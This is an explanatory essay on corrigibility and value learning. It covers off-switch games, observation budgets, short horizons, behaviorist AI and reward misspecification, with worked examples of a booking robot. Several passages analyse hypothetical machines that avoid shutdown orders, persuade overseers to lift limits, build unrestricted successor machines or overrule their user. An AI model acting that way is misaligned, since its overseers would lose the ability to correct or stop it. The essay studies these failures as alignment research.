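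But uncertainty about how strongly Alice prefers an option isn't enough to keep Rob deferring to her. If Rob is certain that she would rather have the hotel than stay at home, it will book the hotel whether she would gain 5 points or 50. Her veto is useful to Rob only if Rob is unsure which option she prefers. That uncertainty is likely to last longest for proposals unlike anything she has chosen before. For example, her past bookings are little evidence of whether she would want to stay in a lighthouse.

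The bell-curve formula from the original off-switch game shows how learning wears this doubt down. Suppose Rob expects a hotel to be worth 10 points more to Alice than staying at home, and her judgement of the difference is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The advantage of deferring over booking at once then depends on Rob's own doubt about the difference:

| Standard deviation of Rob's belief | Advantage of deferring |
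|---|---|
| 20 | +3.2 |
| 10 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −1.3 |
| 0 | −1.6 |

Rob stops deferring when the standard deviation falls to about 11, roughly the size of Alice's own errors. Rob is still uncertain at that point, but it knows her preference about as reliably as she can report it.

Simulations in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* show that a robot's deference also depends on whether its learning method preserves its uncertainty. The researchers simulated 1,000 people, each of whom sent the robot 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of a person's preferences never deferred, although 30 choices could not have settled what those preferences were. Three other versions tracked their uncertainty with varying accuracy and made much the same decisions as one another.

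### When there is no preference to learn

Some doubt might remain because people's preferences are incomplete, meaning they don't rank every pair of options. Alice might care about both comfort and price without a fixed rate for trading one for the other. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine what happens when a robot learns from someone like Alice but forces her to choose.

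Suppose one hotel is 10 points better than another for comfort and 10 points worse for price. Each time Alice chooses between them, she settles on a weight for comfort, which averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05. She picks the comfortable hotel whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens 84% of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single, complete set of preferences will conclude that the comfortable hotel is 1 point better and that she makes a mistake 16% of the time. If it is certain of this, it won't defer to her, because she might make the same "mistake" again.

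Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who provide data for training language models usually have to say which of two answers is better. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the options. The robot then learns a separate utility for each thing the person cares about, and prefers one action to another only if it is clearly better on all of them, or by a related test. If the person is rational, no other action is then clearly better than deferring, whether or not the robot is still uncertain.

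More information can't remove this kind of doubt, because even a complete scan of Alice's brain wouldn't reveal a ranking she doesn't have. But it is only a weak reason to defer. When two actions can't be compared, the robot has no reason to prefer booking the hotel itself or asking her, and Benavoli and colleagues treat the choice as undecided. Designers would need to add a rule that people settle such cases, and that rule would rest on a view about who should decide, not on the value of information. If Alice also makes real errors and the robot has no uncertainty, the robot still does better not to defer. For shutdown orders, Benavoli and colleagues instead rely on a ranking in which obeying the order always comes before the task.

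### A budget for observation

Designers could also limit what the machine is allowed to find out. The simplest limit is a budget, such as a maximum number of records it may read before it has to ask. In the earlier example, Alice was equally likely to be thrifty, preferring a cheap hotel by 20 points, or comfort-loving, preferring an expensive one by 10. Suppose Rob can propose the cheap hotel and book the expensive one if she refuses. Each cheap booking Rob finds in her records lowers the error rate at which it would still defer to her:

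| Cheap bookings Rob has read | Probability that she is thrifty | Highest error rate at which Rob defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 77% | 13% |
| 2 | 91% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 97% | 1.4% |

If Alice is wrong 5% of the time, Rob keeps deferring with a budget of one booking but may not with a budget of two. Designers would have to set the limit very precisely, and the right limit would depend on what the records happened to contain.

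With only two hotels, the budget barely reduces Rob's usefulness. Knowing her type for certain would score 10 points more than always booking the expensive one, and deferring to her without reading anything scores 9.25 more. The loss grows with more options, as in the earlier case of ten hotels. A budget that covers the world as well as people may also reduce deference, as it did for the assistant that couldn't tell "some" bugs from "many".

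A budget leaves the machine wanting the information it can't have. This matters if the machine expects the limit to be lifted, since the argument that a machine can anticipate its own future learning then applies. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.6 and learning first would be worth 0.9, as before, but the machine may not learn anything more at present. It thinks there is a probability q that its designers will soon lift the limit. If they don't, it can still shut down later and get 0.6. If the delay loses k, it does better to stay on when

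0.3 × q > k

If k is 0.03, any chance above one in ten is enough. The machine would also gain by increasing that chance, for example by persuading people that the limit was too strict.

### Short planning horizons

Designers could also build a machine that gives no weight to anything beyond a certain time. The benefits of study often come slowly, so a short horizon gives the machine less reason to study. Rob would give up as many as 75 points to read Alice's records if it counted all 50 trips in a year, but at most 6 if it counted only the next four.

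A short horizon also weakens the motive to resist shutdown. In Freedman and Gleave's game of 100 rounds, a machine that considered only the current round would gain nothing by ignoring the order to switch off.

This limit works better than a budget when the machine might expect the limit to be lifted. A machine that places no value on what happens next year has no reason to protect itself for what it might learn or do by then. But the limit has to apply to what the machine values. If the machine values the distant future and merely can't plan that far ahead, a faster computer could remove the limit, and the machine would have a reason to seek one.

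The drawback of a short horizon is that Alice does care about next year, so Rob's designers have to leave part of her utility out of its goal. Rob would then be poor at long projects, and might book a cheap ticket today that caused her trouble in six months. A short horizon also does little to restrain a machine that learns quickly. If Rob can read ten years of email in a second, it gets the benefit well within the horizon. And the confident Rob decided against deferring even when there was only a single booking and no future to consider.

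### Machines that don't model minds

Yudkowsky has proposed a more radical limit. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a "genie", an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, such a machine might know almost nothing about human psychology and still understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology.

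Arbital's proposal has aims besides limiting what the machine learns about people. It is meant to keep the machine from using detailed models of its programmers to manipulate them, and from simulating people in such detail that the simulations might be conscious and suffer. It is also meant to stop the machine from reasoning about distant superintelligences and to make it harder for the machine to improve itself.

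Enforcing the limit would be difficult. One approach needs a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human or anything people have partly shaped, including hotel prices, traffic and almost any written text. Another uses an AI that doesn't improve itself and whose methods its designers understand, and people must approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. Arbital notes that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI asked permission to model some new aspect of human life every second. Today's leading AI systems are language models trained on human writing, so they would break the rule from the start.

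Arbital calls the limit "a very severe restriction" because it rules out many obvious ways of finding out what people value. A commenter on the page would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and suspects that an AI that became dangerous as soon as it thought about people would have some deeper fault.

The proposal would certainly keep a machine from learning people's values by scanning their brains, but the machine might still not defer. It would know a lot about the world and very little about people, like the assistant in the File Deletion game that knew only the type of code and had a reason to bypass Alice. The machine would also need some model of people to see why a stop order was evidence about their values. Without one, it would learn nothing from human choices, which is the useless side of Arbital's dilemma. The approved class could include a very simple model,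 such as "people press the switch when the plan is bad", but the machine would defer only as long as it trusted that model. Arbital accepts that, for such a machine, most of the problem of corrigibility would still need to be solved by other means.

A behaviorist machine might also expect its designers to lift the limit, or it might find a way around it. Arbital therefore requires the limit to remain stable when the machine reflects on its own design, and warns that the machine might create models of people outside itself. A machine that could invent nanotechnology could presumably build a second machine without the limit. It would have a reason to if it was trying to serve human values and knew it lacked information about them. The limit is more likely to last in a machine with a narrow task, such as designing a better battery, because knowing more about people would hardly help with that.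 But such a machine is no longer a value-uncertain agent, and its designers would have to find some other reason for it to obey.

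## When independent learning reaches the wrong values

Some defenders of assistance games don't mind if a machine eventually stops deferring. If it has learned what people want, they argue, it will refuse an order only when obeying would leave people worse off by their own standards. Parents likewise don't leave home for good when an angry toddler tells them to, because the toddler would be worse off. If the machine is wrong to think that shutdown would be bad for people, the problem is its mistaken beliefs, which would make almost any design unsafe. On this view, fully updated deference is mostly the old problem of a bad prior. Developers may make that problem worse if they select machines more for getting things done than for having true beliefs.

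Milli and colleagues worked out when it helps for a robot to disobey. In their model, a human orders a robot to take some action at each step. The robot uses her orders to estimate what she wants, then does whatever looks best. They call its extra reward over always obeying the autonomy advantage. A robot with the right prior and the right model of her behaviour has this advantage whenever she isn't perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. It can gain more from disobeying if she makes many mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn from her.

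Critics reply that uncertainty was supposed to protect people from the designers' errors. But once the machine has absorbed all the evidence, the outcome depends on the rule it used to turn evidence into values. Designers therefore still need a rule that would give the right answer with unlimited evidence. Many alignment researchers think finding one is extremely hard, and had hoped that a machine open to correction would let them do without one.

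Supporters can answer that the limit is a long way off. Cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the best available account of human judgement was always good enough for the machines then in use. That is most plausible as a stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science themselves. Designers could also have a weak machine learn human values first, then inspect its conclusions before a powerful machine acts on them. This would catch the errors that people can recognise.

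### A reward function with the wrong sign

Carey built a series of small games to show what happens when the machine's beliefs are wrong in a way that evidence can't fix. The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 point, and a bold one, worth 2 − 52θ points, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bold action is therefore worth either 2 points or −50, and only the human knows which.

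There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the machine to calculate the value of the bold action as 2 + 52θ. The machine then expects the bold action to earn either 2 or 54 points, and prefers it whatever θ is. The human's orders can't change this preference, because the machine uses them only to learn about θ. It treats an order to do anything else as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make.

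The error and the harmful value of θ coincide in 5% of cases. Each of these cases loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. The other 95% gain at most 2 points each, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6 whatever the human does, and she would do better not to switch the machine on.

Carey then added a shutdown order and varied how the machine treated it:

| Version of the game | What the faulty machine does | Expected value for the human |
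|---|---|---|
| No shutdown order | Takes the bold action | Negative |
| It decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but it can avoid receiving the order | Avoids it | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working machine | Zero |
| Reward matches what it would lose by stopping, and avoidance has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
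| The same reward, but avoidance brings a small gain | Avoids the order | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human first orders the safe action. A working machine obeys and earns 1 point. A faulty one goes for the bold action, but the human orders it to shut down on the way, so it stops and earns 0. The expected value is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, and a 10% chance of so drastic an error is high. The games are still a fair test of the off-switch argument, because people want a switch most when something else has already gone wrong. The theorems about deference assume that the machine's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence, which isn't true of a machine with the wrong reward function or the wrong prior. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately from the rest of the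 system.

### A consideration missing from the model

A less dramatic error is to leave out something people care about. Suppose Rob knows that Alice likes comfort and low prices, but its model of her includes nothing else. Alice orders Rob to book a hotel that is shabbier and more expensive than another hotel, because it is beside the hospital where her father is a patient. However Rob weighs comfort against price, the order makes no sense, so Rob concludes that she has made a mistake and books the other hotel.

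Milli and colleagues simulated errors of this kind with robots that chose among ten actions at each step and a human who cared about ten features of those actions. When a robot's model lacked some of the features, it disobeyed more than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning that people would have been better off with a robot that followed every order. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still ended up with the full advantage. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

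How the robot estimated her preferences also mattered. One version used the preferences that best fitted her orders, and it took the same actions even if it was wrong about how often she made mistakes. The supposedly optimal robot combined her orders with a prior, and the same error could change its actions. The cruder robot was also at least as likely as any other to follow her first order. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer it while models of people remain poor.

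### The dispute over the prior

Russell thinks his critics have assumed an absurd prior. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, he objects that the machine in the paperclip example ends up certain of a terrible utility function. That could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except a universe full of paperclips in one of three colours. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

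One remedy is to give some probability to every utility function that a computer program could express. Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real designers would have to approximate it, and each approximation could introduce an error. A wide prior also doesn't supply an observation model relating people's behavior to their values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine that merely prefers simple explanations can't tell whether people want what they pursue or the opposite.

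Russell also argues that the prior needn't be perfect. Suppose it excludes people's true utility function, U*, but includes one that is 0.1% different, U′. He defines this to mean that if the machine maximises U′, people still get at least 99.9% of what they would have got if it had maximised U*. That is probably far better than they could manage alone, even if the machine never lets them correct it.

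This follows from his definition, which measures the error by its consequences. But designers control how closely their description resembles human values, and a small error in that description can have consequences of any size. Suppose people care equally about a thousand things, and a machine leaves one out and puts all its resources into the other 999. People lose about a thousandth of the total if the benefits add up, but they lose everything if the missing item is oxygen.

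Yudkowsky expects something closer to the second outcome. He says that any rule people can now state would lead the machine to an average utility function far from human values, and that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell answers that having a machine search for human values is real progress, much as writing an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a correct learning rule is probably far simpler than human values, but he doesn't think anyone knows the rule. And if someone found it, the resulting machine would be safe to leave in charge but would still refuse correction, so if its programmers had left out one line of code, it wouldn't let them put the line back.

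Yudkowsky is confident that he could find the fatal flaw in any learning rule someone proposed, but he doesn't prove that every rule now available would fail so badly. People give a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be killed, for example, and only a very strange learning rule would miss it. The greater danger may be in choices that nobody has ever faced. Alice's everyday actions don't show how she would rank two very different futures for humanity, so a machine that learned only from her actions would depend heavily on its assumptions about how she plans. It could also ask her, or read what people have written about such futures, which would help if it could tell how far to trust what they said.

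### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors the usual models of behaviour can tolerate if the learner has unlimited data. They found that a model of people as perfectly rational tolerates none. But the noisily rational model still identifies the best course of action as long as people choose the best option in each situation more often than any other. If the learner also has to rank every possible course of action correctly, the noisily rational model tolerates only a wrong estimate of how error-prone people are.

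Under every standard model, an agent that is wrong about how much people discount the future can infer the wrong values. Suppose Alice takes a refund of 100 euros today instead of 108 in a year. If she discounts the future by 10% a year, the later refund is worth about 97 euros to her now, so impatience explains her choice. If Rob assumes she discounts it by 5%, he calculates that the later refund is worth about 103 to her, and he has to invent another reason for her choice, such as a dislike of paperwork. An agent can also infer the wrong values if it is wrong about the effects of people's actions.

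Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that these mistakes can cause the problem even when they are very small. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every course of action identically, to 1. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, a learner can infer a reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as nearly unrelated to the truth. The proof uses reward functions with large bonuses and penalties that cancel out at one discount rate. At a slightly different rate, they don't fully cancel, and the remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

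They also proved that no continuous model of behaviour is safe against small deviations in how people act. With β at 10, someone who values the expensive hotel 0.2 points above the cheap one books it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference books it 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point is enough to confuse the two. The measure doesn't include how strongly people feel, so this counts as a complete reversal, although neither person would much mind getting the wrong hotel.

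Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found a bad worst case, in which an arbitrarily small error in the model produces a very large error in the inferred reward. But to construct it, they had to change people's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they proved that

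average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

Here c is a positive constant that comes from the condition. Roughly, the condition requires that if caring more about comfort has led someone to choose the expensive hotel, caring even more never makes her switch back. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, so designers can't assume it holds.

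They tested the result in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. Some of their simulated players underestimated the role of chance, some were short-sighted and some were still learning. The researchers also trained a model on ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. In each test, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour. But the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

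Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank every action in opposite orders. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this criticism in a longer treatment. The two sets of results are compatible because they answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether a learner can be sure of avoiding a large error, and one bad reward function is enough to show that it can't. Hong and colleagues ask what usually happens when the errors are natural ones. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers could rule out the troublesome reward functions in advance, but designers would have to be sure that they hadn't ruled out the true one, which raises the dispute over the prior again.

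Papers from 2026 mostly support the view that small errors are manageable under favourable conditions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal. Under the paper's assumptions, the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the demonstrator's own mistaken one, apart from the usual estimation error. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the bound on the bias from a faulty model of the situation shrinks with the square root of the model's error, so halving the bound requires cutting that error to a quarter. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier models of human error assumed that people's behaviour stays the same over time. Alice's first bookings in an unfamiliar city may reflect what she didn't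 yet know about it more than what she likes.

### How more evidence can entrench an error

Suppose Alice loves comfort, but her employer makes her use a booking site that hides most of the expensive rooms. As a result, 70% of her bookings are for the cheap hotel. Rob doesn't know about the site. As before, it thinks that a thrifty Alice would book the cheap hotel with probability 0.88 and a comfort-loving Alice with probability 0.27, and it starts with even odds. Each cheap booking multiplies the odds that she is thrifty by about 3.3, and each expensive one divides them by about 6.1. With seven cheap bookings in every ten, the cheap ones win:

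| Bookings Rob has read | Probability that she is thrifty | Highest error rate at which Rob defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| 50 | Over 99.9999% | About 1 in 3 million |

The last column assumes, as before, that Rob can propose the cheap hotel and book the expensive one if she refuses. Rob becomes more wrong and less willing to defer to her. If the site had pushed her into the cheap hotel only half the time, Rob would have become just as certain that she loved comfort, and would have been right. Bayesian learning concentrates probability on the available explanation that best fits the data, even if none is true.

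*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same thing in a general bound on how far a learner's predictions can be from people's behaviour. Some terms in the bound shrink in proportion to the number of observations, but the term for misspecification stays the same however much data the learner has. The bound concerns predictions of behaviour, and a learner can predict behaviour well while being wrong about the values behind it.

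Alice's corrections also have less effect on Rob as it reads more records. Suppose Rob has read 20 bookings, thinks that Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and is free to overrule her. If she refuses the cheap hotel, Rob is still 94% sure that she is thrifty, so it books the hotel anyway. She would have to refuse three times to change its decision, or six times if it had read 50 bookings, and this works only if Rob treats each refusal as separate evidence.

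Some defenders of Bayesian machines reply that a good reasoner would notice that something was wrong. Six independent slips in a row have a probability of 1 in 64 million, so Rob ought to suspect that the true explanation isn't on its list. A thrifty Alice should also have chosen the cheap hotel in about 44 of the 50 bookings, but she chose it in 35. A scientist would question the model at that point, but Rob will do so only if its designers have given it some way to consider explanations that aren't on its list.

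Milli and colleagues propose a test of this kind. The robot obeys every order during a trial period (ten orders in their simulations), then counts how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. A robot with a good model would have followed nearly all of them, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model lacks something people care about. In that case, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots whose models had missing features and did not harm the others.

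Carey describes an error that this test would miss. Suppose Rob can't distinguish refundable rooms from non-refundable ones, and Alice always orders a refundable room. Rob sees her order "a room" every time, as predicted. After the trial period, it books non-refundable rooms for her indefinitely. If a machine confused shutting down with carrying on, it could pass the test and then ignore every order to stop. A test can reveal only errors that lead to wrong predictions, and the machine makes those predictions using its own categories.

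### Whether costs or penalties would help

Limiting how many bookings Rob reads would keep it deferring to Alice for longer, but the burden of answering its questions would make it stop sooner. After 20 bookings, Rob thinks that asking a perfectly reliable Alice would gain only 0.03 points, so even the slightest interruption to her is enough to stop it asking. Asking would actually get her the expensive hotel, which she values 10 points more, but Rob misses this because it decides whether to ask using the same faulty model it uses to decide what she wants.

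Skalse and Abate mention side-effect penalties as one way to act on a reward function that may be wrong. In Carey's first game, the faulty machine learns nothing about θ from the human's orders, so it expects the bold action to be worth 28 points, the average of 2 and 54, while the safe action is worth 1. A penalty of more than 27 points on the bold action would make even the faulty machine choose the safe action. A working machine would also choose it, so people would get 1 point every time. That is slightly more than the 0.9 from the hard-coded shutdown, but they would give up the extra point that the bold action sometimes brings.

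But if the sign error had made a loss of 5,000 points look like a gain, a penalty of 27 would be too small to matter. A penalty on changes to the world also wouldn't prevent the mistake in the hotel case, because Rob reaches the wrong conclusion by reading old bookings and acts on it by reserving an ordinary room, and neither step changes the world much.
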